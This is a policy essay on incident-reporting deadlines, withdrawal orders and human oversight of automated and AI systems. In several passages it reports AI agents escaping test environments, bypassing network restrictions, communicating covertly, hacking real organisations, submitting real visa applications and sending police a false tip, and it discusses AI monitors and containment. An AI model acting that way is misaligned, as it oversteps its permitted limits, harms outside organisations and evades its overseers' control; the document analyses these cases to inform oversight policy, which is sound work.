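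The NCSC expects this problem to get worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the agency argues attackers will soon be able to run fully autonomous attacks. The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find weaknesses and defend against attacks, and Computer Weekly reports that the agents would not necessarily need human intervention.

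Yet Dave Chismon, the same agency's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks such defences aren't ready. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), he argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. An attacker's program can easily check whether it has succeeded, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's program works on live systems and often has no clear sign of success. Because a bad firewall rule can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent, Chismon wants a human to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

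Chismon's standard is too strict for the clerk's laptop if it means approving "each action" beforehand. Waiting ten minutes can do far more harm than isolating the laptop by mistake, and an analyst can still answer for the rule that allowed the isolation. Chismon is right about a firewall change that affects a whole hospital, because nobody can yet reliably predict what an AI agent's change will break. *Cyber Shield* is a plan, while Chismon's warning describes what works now, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

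In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). But it also said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections, and finding them faster. Their tools were also noisy and fairly easy to detect.

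This weakens the case for giving software wide powers. A company can remove an old key or close an unneeded connection during office hours, with time to check what depends on it. If it does that work, fewer intruders get in and fewer managers have to make decisions at 2 a.m. But prevention doesn't help a hospital that already has an intruder in its network, and many organisations haven't done the work. Narrow automatic containment is still sensible for the attacks that get through.

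The November finding also describes attacks made largely with cheap, openly available models, and stronger models could produce different results. On 1 December, after two AI models beat the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching in hours. Exposing fewer systems is familiar good practice and leaves people plenty of time to think. Patching in hours would leave much less time for testing than CISA's three-day limit does, but it is only advice, and no regulator will fine a British company for spending an extra day on a doubtful patch.

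## What deadlines apply when an AI system misbehaves or must be withdrawn?

When an AI agent breaks into somebody else's network, the company running the agent is responsible for finding out, even though it isn't the victim. For a while, it may be the only one that can detect the break-in. This became a real problem in 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

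Governments have responded mostly with reporting deadlines. These are the main ones:

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock | Can the company add details later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident | Yes |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point | Yes, under the code of practice |
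| EU code of practice for those models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Becoming aware that the model was involved | Yes, with updates at least every four weeks |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 for the same imminent risks | Determining that an incident happened, or having facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | A short description is enough at first |
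| White House demand of October 2026 | "Immediately" | An incident involving the company's models | Unspecified |

Illinois has a 72-hour rule that also takes effect at the start of 2027.

### The European and state rules

The EU AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A company that supplies a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did, and always within the limits in the table. The company may send an incomplete report first. It must also inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause, so a quick, short notice lets engineers start the repair sooner.

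These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under a postponement the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they apply no later than December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement does not cover the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Their developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice does. Companies that signed it promise a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident.

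California's rule has applied since January 2026. The first report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and the company can amend it. New York shortened the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), which quotes the statute, explains that the 72 hours also start when a company learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident happened. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

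Few incidents trigger either state's deadline. New York's law mainly covers catastrophes, such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and cases where a company loses control of a model and somebody is hurt. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no escape so far has clearly met this definition, which California and Illinois essentially share. The choice between a 15-day and a three-day deadline therefore made no difference for most incidents in 2026.

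The European definition is broader but disputed. OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report this, because the attack caused no death, injury, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, covers cyberattacks by a model. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which is the first real test of how much a company must disclose and when.

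### "Immediately"

The US has no general federal law on this. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the incident exposes personal data, harms consumers, matters to investors or falls under industry-specific rules.

On 9 October the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and quickly repair any harm. It said this was "not optional" and that it would not tolerate delayed notification. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and note that it left enforcement and penalties unclear.

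The statement lacks most of what makes a deadline binding, although it sounds stricter than any of the laws. It doesn't define an incident, set a number of hours or name a penalty. A lawyer at an AI company couldn't tell from it whether the time limit starts when a monitoring program raises an alert or when an engineer confirms it, or whether a model's rude email to a stranger counts as an incident. Several weeks later, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required such reports.

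Companies still have reasons to comply. The task force refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI developers, and the government has other ways to hurt a company that displeases it. The details may also become clearer, since Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Until that process exists, the safest course for a company is to report early and often, which could overwhelm officials with trivial cases but wouldn't stop anyone at the company from investigating properly.

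### What must happen before a system restarts

A week after the White House statement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance on AI agents that misbehave in training or testing. CISA also sets the patching deadlines for federal agencies. The three agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", as the administration does.

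NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby breaches limits its operator set to define the task or keep people in control. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company was harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions, its actions count as instructed, so the trick itself is not a control incident. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

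Suppose a company tells an agent to test a copy of a payroll system. If the agent gets into the real system instead, that is a control incident, even if it changes nothing there. If it finds a working password for the real system but a network rule happens to block its access, that is probably a near-miss. Neither would come close to the thresholds in New York or California.

The agencies want companies to be able to block or terminate an agent rapidly after either kind of event. They also recommend that companies plan responses to defined scenarios in advance and build software that carries them out automatically. Restarting is meant to take longer, because the company should first verify and strengthen containment, the barriers that keep an agent inside its permitted area. Hoefer adds that, under the guidance, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did and find the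 root cause. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for senior executives to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, and only once they know the risks.

This provisional stop is like a trading halt, except that it ends when people have understood the problem rather than after 15 minutes. It gives people the most time for the decision that could wrongly put the agent back to work. OpenAI's experience suggests why that matters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company removed a channel its agents had been using without permission and restarted its evaluations, and that the agents set up another channel within days. Evidently, OpenAI hadn't fixed what made the first one possible.

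Even when a paused training run has no deadline for restarting, managers have a reason to accept the first plausible explanation, because idle computers are expensive and competitors gain time to catch up. An executive who approves a restart without reading the analysis is rubber-stamping it, however senior they are. The guidance is voluntary, so whether a restart gets a proper review still depends largely on the company.

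### Who can order a withdrawal

Reporting an incident does not by itself stop the system. If a company that supplies a high-risk system has reason to think the system breaks the EU AI Act's requirements, it must also immediately correct the system, disable it, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers, as appropriate. "Immediately" is less alarming here than it sounds, because the company must first judge what is wrong, and it chooses the remedy.

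A national authority can also order a supplier to fix, withdraw or recall an AI system within no more than 15 working days if it finds that the system presents a risk and breaks the rules. Before issuing the order, the authority must normally give the supplier at least ten working days to be heard, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. In an ordinary case, European law therefore gives people on both sides weeks to examine the evidence. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

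On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

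The department made the decision, and Anthropic carried it out. Customers went without the models for 19 days, but the dates don't indicate how long Anthropic had to comply. A short deadline would have displaced less judgment than it does for a takedown order, because Anthropic had no post to interpret. It knew which two models the department meant, and a company can almost immediately switch off a model that runs on its own computers.

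In a case like this, a short deadline removes the time to object. The company needs that time to tell the department about facts officials may have missed, ask a court to intervene, and warn customers who depend on the models. The loss might be small if officials had already weighed the evidence carefully, but otherwise nobody with the power to change the decision reviewed it before it took effect. Either way, 19 days is a long time for a business whose products rely on one of the models, so a wrongful withdrawal is much harder to put right than a wrongful trading halt.

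Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI laboratories an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything. The June order is an exception, since an outsider did stop something. They also distinguish the technical ability to stop a system from the institutional ability, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide. The Commerce Department clearly had the authority. It is less clear whether its officials had enough information and time, and the date on the order doesn't show whether they did.

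### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found out in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, according to Hoefer.

Suppose the tip was sent on 15 July, found on 25 September and reported on 5 October. Anthropic would have taken 72 days to find it and another ten to report it. A 72-hour reporting deadline, if it had applied, would have cut the total from 82 days to 75. Saving those seven days would have some value, since a detective could waste them on an invented lead. But the police would still have waited more than ten weeks, because every deadline based on a company's knowledge starts only when the company notices the problem.

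The same search turned up an older case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, so the first application had gone unnoticed for about four months.

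Finding such cases takes a lot of reading. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. At six minutes each, reading all the records would take 14,100 hours, which is four weeks of full-time work for about 88 people. Whatever the law requires, software has to choose most of what people read here, and how well it chooses determines whether the reporting deadline ever starts to run.

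A tighter deadline could make this slightly worse. Hoefer points out that a candid report can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. A company that risks a fine if it reports late and a lawsuit if it reports everything it finds has some reason not to look very hard for problems. New York reduces this problem by exempting the reports from its public records law, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

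### OpenAI's traffic in May

Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated when they were supposed to be separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

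In this case, the company noticed something early but took about two months to understand what it was, so it is hard to say when a reporting deadline would have started to run. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, which could plausibly mean July. Under New York's wording, a regulator could argue for May, but only if the traffic alone supported a reasonable belief that a serious incident had happened, and the engineers apparently had no such belief.

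If OpenAI had been obliged to report the traffic within 72 hours, officials would have received a report of odd connections from people who didn't know what they meant. That report alone would probably have achieved little, and the deadline wouldn't have helped the engineers interpret the traffic. It might have helped if other companies had reported the same thing, because an agency that sees several such reports can find a pattern that no single company can. This is the best argument for sharing near-misses, which the federal guidance encourages.

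The engineers also had enough time, since they had two months. They needed someone whose job was to pursue the question, or a rule that unexplained traffic stops the test until somebody can explain it. Knight Capital's staff were in a similar position in 2012, when they looked for the fault while the faulty software kept trading. A rule that stopped the test on a measurable trigger, such as any connection outside an approved list, would not have required the engineers to recognise the danger first.

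### When the report itself was late

In two other cases, much of the delay was in reporting the incident. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and waited a month to tell the government, according to Fischer and Presta. It then sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

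A reporting deadline would have helped in Australia. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A 72-hour rule that allowed a short first notice would have brought the news almost four weeks earlier and left the company just as much time to investigate.

Google's case raises the question of who has to report. The hacking happened during a test run by an outside laboratory, so Google and the laboratory could each have expected the other to report it. A deadline is of little use if neither organisation knows that it has one. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need work.

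### Reporting in hours, stopping in minutes

Deadlines for reporting AI incidents, like those for reporting breaches, displace little human judgment because a company can correct its report later. If a company reports to New York on Monday that its model may have caused an injury and learns on Thursday that it didn't, the model will have stayed in use in the meantime.

An order to stop a system within minutes would be different, because someone would have to decide before the deadline whether to stop it. None of the rules described here sets such a limit. Suppose one required companies to stop any agent within five minutes of a sign that it had left its permitted area. Suppose also that a company runs 20,000 agent tasks a day, that its monitoring software wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or 100, and that an engineer needs 30 minutes to investigate each one. No engineer could finish within five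 minutes, so software would have to make every stop.

For test runs, this would probably be worthwhile. A mistaken stop wastes half an hour of an agent's work, and an agent that carries on can do a great deal of damage in that time. People would spend 50 hours a day on the false alarms, which is work for six or seven employees. They would take as long as they needed to review each case before the restart, and the stop itself would have harmed almost nobody.

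But if the five-minute rule applied to a whole model, the same software could cut off millions of users because of one false alarm. A hospital might lose the program that summarises its patients' records, and a company's customer service could stop working. The person who could have prevented this harm would see the case only afterwards. A deadline in minutes therefore makes sense for a single agent whose work can wait, but for a model that many people depend on, it would leave the most consequential decision to software.

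Even for single agents, the benefit depends on what happens to the 100 stopped tasks. If the tasks' owners are waiting, engineers will feel pressure to restart them quickly. After months of daily false alarms, engineers facing a queue of 100 may start to approve restarts after a glance. The agencies' guidance allows for severity scores, which could reserve executives and full investigations for the serious cases, but it can't keep engineers attentive after dozens of false alarms in a day.

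### Approving an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask their user for permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. Even with no legal deadline and as much time as they want, users often stop reading these requests. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these permission requests. On its own, this is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, since most requests are harmless. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users turned the requests off in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

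Users have understandable reasons to approve an agent's requests without reading them. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Reading a request properly takes a minute, while glancing at it and clicking "approve" takes ten seconds. A user who reads every request spends about 83 more minutes a day and catches one harmful request every ten days, after almost 14 extra hours of reading. Glancing therefore saves time overall if the typical harm is a deleted file that takes an hour to restore. The harm would far outweigh the time saved if it were typically a lost customer database, but a user who only glances may not find that out for years.

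People who stop approving each action can still control an agent. The same Anthropic research found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Some had apparently moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, watching for trouble instead of approving everything. That may well be better supervision than clicking "approve" a hundred times. But it works only while they are watching, and an agent is most useful to people who want to do something else while it runs.

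Chris Painter, the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers also rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they are testing, Johnson reports. The companies cite the volume of data as the reason. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone, and experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favoured a combination of people, technical barriers and AI. People were displaced from this work because there was more data than the companies were prepared to pay people to read, not because of a deadline, and doubling every deadline in the table would not change that.

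## Does requiring human oversight by law protect it from a short deadline?

If companies won't pay people to review automated decisions, a law can require them to. Several European laws do this in some form, but none of the main ones guarantees a reviewer a minimum time for each case, so they may not protect human review when another rule shortens a deadline. The time limits they do set are mostly on how long the person affected has to wait.

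| Law | When it calls for a person | Rule about time | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While a high-risk system is in use | None per case | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | For decisions with serious effects, with exceptions | A company must normally answer a request for review within a month | Since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 20 | When a user complains about a moderation decision | The decision must be "timely" | Since February 2024 for all but small platforms |
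| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Before a decision with serious effects, or afterwards if the person asks | None per case | Since February 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly a rule about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the current text, suppliers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
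- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

A supplier can do all of this and still sell the system to a customer whose staff have no time to use any of it. The border guards with 12 seconds per traveller could have a clear display, a warning about automation bias and an override button, and still have no chance to question the machine's decisions.

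Article 14 comes closest to a staffing rule in its requirements for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. Even with this rule, both people can miss the same mistake if they are rushed.

Organisations that use a high-risk system have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the "necessary support". A regulator could reasonably count time as support, because a trained reviewer can't do much without it. But the article also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources, and an employer would surely cite that to defend a heavy caseload. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight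 Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining a clear standard for "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

These duties don't bind anyone yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the dates in the table. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

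### The SCHUFA judgment

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company normally can't use automation alone to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. It can if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

A company could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

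The judgment could apply to hurried review even if no one measures how long each review takes. An employee with 30 seconds per application has little choice but to follow the score, and the lender's records would show how rarely its decisions differ from the scores. But the court didn't define strong reliance, and careful employees would also usually agree with an accurate score. If the score counts as an automated decision, an exception may still allow it.

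Article 22 probably doesn't cover most removals of single posts, because few affect the author as seriously as being refused a loan. It might well cover the suspension of an account that someone depends on for income.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Companies therefore can't use a token signature to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions, but those rules are also looser than before. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

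A British company can now usually automate a decision fully, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. So if a deadline leaves no time for review beforehand, the company can lawfully wait until after the decision and offer review only to people who ask.

A company that does want its review to count has to meet the standards of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), calls for a trained reviewer who considers the relevant data and has the authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. Every decision must be reviewed this way, so spot checks aren't enough, and the company should record how the person was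 involved. The ICO sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from LOTI, a London body that helps councils use technology, calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent", which favours speed at least as much as time to think. The EDPS checklist is a rare exception in including a maximum workload for each shift.

The ICO does consider workload when it examines real cases. *Meaningful human involvement*, its report on recruitment software, found that most employers believed their managers made the decisions and the software only advised them. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers with many applications from relying too heavily on the scores. In one case study, a manager who had been trained to review every score read the applications marked green but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO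 treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button for each.

The guidance may become firmer. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) says that courts will have to take the ICO's coming code into account. In parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) also lets ministers specify which arrangements count as meaningful involvement. They could use that power to rule out reviews shorter than a set time, or to declare a quick glance sufficient.

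### 1,000 complaints and ten reviewers

Suppose a social media platform receives 1,000 complaints a day about posts it has removed, and ten reviewers each spend seven hours a day on them. The reviewers have 4,200 minutes in total, or 4.2 minutes per complaint.

This may be enough if most complaints are simple. If 900 take two minutes each and 100 take 15, the reviewers need 3,300 minutes and have time to spare. But if 200 take 15 minutes, the reviewers need 4,600 minutes, and the platform should hire an eleventh reviewer.

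If 3,000 complaints arrive on Monday and the platform has to decide them the same day, each gets 1.4 minutes. If the platform can spread the work over a five-day week, with the usual 1,000 arriving on each of the other four days, each gets three minutes.

Article 20 of the DSA applies directly to these complaints. It requires the platform to decide them diligently, under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. An average of 4.2 minutes doesn't in itself breach this requirement. The platform would breach it if the reviewers simply confirmed whatever the software proposed, and arguably if hard cases plainly needed more time than the reviewers could give them. Enarsson notes that the DSA uses 24 hours as a benchmark for suspected hate speech and allows longer for some content, without specifying how much longer.

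If the ten reviewers were checking refused loans instead, the GDPR and the British test would apply. Four minutes might be enough to correct a wrong address but not to read 20 pages of accounts. A British lender whose review failed the test would be making automated decisions, and it would break the law if it hadn't provided the safeguards.

The AI Act's human oversight rules will apply to credit scoring from December 2027, but giving reviewers 4.2 minutes would breach them only if the "necessary support" they require includes enough time. The rules won't apply to the removed posts, because ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

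### How anyone would find out

The time on a record makes a late decision easy to prove, but a hurried decision is hard to tell from a careful one. A company that can't both meet the deadline and review carefully therefore has good reason to put the deadline first. India's rules create the same imbalance because they set a three-hour limit and also require "appropriate human oversight".

The DSA requires disclosures that let outsiders estimate how much time reviewers at the largest platforms have for each complaint. Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how many decisions they reverse and the median time they take. The median includes waiting time, so a ten-second review after a two-day wait would look thorough. But the largest platforms must also publish how many people they assign to moderation, including complaints. Anyone can divide those people's available hours by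 the number of complaints, though the result is rough because the same people may do other work.

The AI Act will require organisations to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. Logs that record when a case opened and closed could reveal a five-second review, but only if an authority asks for them. Companies may have little other evidence of human oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight.

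The ICO learned more by examining how managers used their dashboards. Such an examination takes far longer than checking for late decisions, so a regulator can realistically do it at only a small share of companies.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

A stricter law could guarantee ten minutes per case and send inspectors to check. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

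1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects people only if overseers can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Overseers can't do so reliably.
4. Officials, courts and the public still accept flawed algorithms because a person is overseeing them.
5. So a requirement for oversight can legitimise a flawed algorithm without making it safe.

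Green supports the claim that overseers are unreliable with evidence that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release. Green also thinks the job itself is fundamentally difficult, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the staff to check the predictions.

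Green's main example of false reassurance is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court knew of concerns about the score's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to address them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it can't change a sentence, and that if it can, judges' discretion doesn't remove the court's concerns.

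Green's argument has almost nothing to do with time pressure. The judges who detained more people weren't necessarily short of time, so a longer deadline might not have improved their decisions. The face-matching experiment also supports Green, because people overruled a good system mostly when it was right.

The weakest step in Green's argument is the claim that oversight leads governments to accept algorithms they would otherwise reject. Green shows that officials cite oversight when they defend an algorithm, but they might have adopted the algorithm anyway and defended it differently. In that case, even poor oversight could be slightly better than none.

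### What defenders of oversight can reply

One reply is that Green's evidence mostly concerns poorly planned oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose that organisations specify who checks what, how much time reviewers have and when they must intervene, then judge the arrangement by whether it reduces harm. An employer could work out how long a typical case takes to review, assign enough reviewers to allow that time and test them with planted errors.

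Green wouldn't object to much of this, but he wants public agencies to show by experiment that people can oversee an algorithm, and then to get public approval, before using it. The European laws generally let an organisation start using a system without such an experiment, though a regulator may later find that the oversight doesn't work. Green's approach would protect people better where mistakes are hard to undo, but it would also delay useful systems.

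Another reply is that a reviewer who catches few mistakes may still catch the worst. Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Of these, 45 cost someone £100 each and five cost £20,000 each. A reviewer who catches ten of the 50, including four of the five expensive ones, prevents about 77% of the harm.

This is plausible when serious mistakes are also obvious, such as a tax bill with three extra zeros. But even an obvious mistake can get through, as when Citigroup's trader clicked past a total more than 3,000 times too large. Some serious mistakes aren't visible in a single case. A reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time can't tell that the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

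There is also direct evidence that some reviewers do better than Green's argument suggests. He acknowledges an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors. YouTube's experience without many of its reviewers in 2020 is further evidence of this. So oversight can work, but not merely because a law requires a person to be present.

Green's remaining objection is that some algorithms would be unjust even if they made no mistakes. Better review can't make such algorithms just, and it may make them harder to oppose.

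### Who takes the blame

When a hurried reviewer misses a mistake, the record shows the reviewer's name. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. Many accounts nevertheless emphasised the operators' errors.

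Green describes something similar in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the police investigation. The chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet by the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated properly, but the chief and the companies were responsible for putting such an unreliable system into use.

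The European laws put their duties on organisations, so a regulator would normally fine the company rather than the reviewer. The company could still discipline or dismiss the reviewer, or tell the public that an employee failed to follow procedure. The records that the ICO recommends could make it easier to blame the reviewer if they show only who approved a decision, but they become evidence against the employer if they also show that the reviewer had 300 cases that day and 1.4 minutes for each.

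Some reviewers deserve blame, for example those who had plenty of time and didn't open the file. An investigator could test whether a reviewer was at fault by giving several equally qualified colleagues the same case, mixed in with others, under the same time limit. If most of them also miss the mistake, disciplining the reviewer won't prevent the next one.

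## How can a rule demand speed and keep human judgment?

A rule with one short deadline often covers both stopping something and finding out whether the stop was right. Stopping it can take a second, but finding out whether that was right can take an hour or a week. Legislators can separate the two jobs in several ways, most of which already exist in law, though each costs money or allows some harm.

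### Separate deadlines for stopping and deciding

The simplest design sets a short deadline for a provisional stop and a longer one for a person's decision. Similarly, when software halts trading on a stock exchange, people use the pause to work out what happened. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about intruders who use AI agents, advises organisations to designate people who can carry out containment steps approved and tested in advance. Staff on duty overnight then already know whether they may disconnect a server.

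India's takedown rule could take the same form. A platform might have three hours to stop people from resharing a post and three days to decide whether to remove it. Anyone who looked for the post could still read it, but it would spread much less. For a joke about a state minister, this would be much better than removing the post without anyone at the platform reading it, but it would be too weak for an intimate image, since one more viewer can do real damage.

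The weakness of a provisional stop is that it can have the same effect as a final one. If nobody can share a post about tomorrow's election for three days, its author gains little when the stop is lifted, because the election will be over.

### What happens if nobody decides

A rule also has to specify what happens if the person misses the deadline. The stop can lapse or continue, or the decision can go to someone more senior. In US federal courts, a judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar limit for AI laboratories. An outside supervisor could order a short emergency stop, only an independent body could extend it, and the laboratory could appeal quickly.

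The right default depends largely on whom the delay harms. If a platform blocks a post and never reviews it, the delay harms the author, so the block should lapse. If a company's software pauses the company's own agent, the company loses the agent's work until somebody reviews the case, so it has a good reason to end the pause, and the pause can safely continue until then. When the delay harms a patient or another outsider, neither default is good, and the case should go quickly to someone else who can decide.

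Both lapsing and escalation have weaknesses. A stop that lapses gives people a reason to flood reviewers with work and wait for the deadline to pass. A senior manager who receives an escalated case usually knows less about it than the absent reviewer, and may approve whatever the software recommends.

### Deadlines that depend on the harm

CISA's patching rules already give agencies between three days and 60, depending on the danger. A deadline for stopping something should also depend on the harm that a mistaken stop would do:

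| | A mistaken stop is easy to reverse | A mistaken stop is hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting can do serious harm within minutes | Software stops it, and a person decides within hours | Software limits what it can do, and a person on call decides within minutes |
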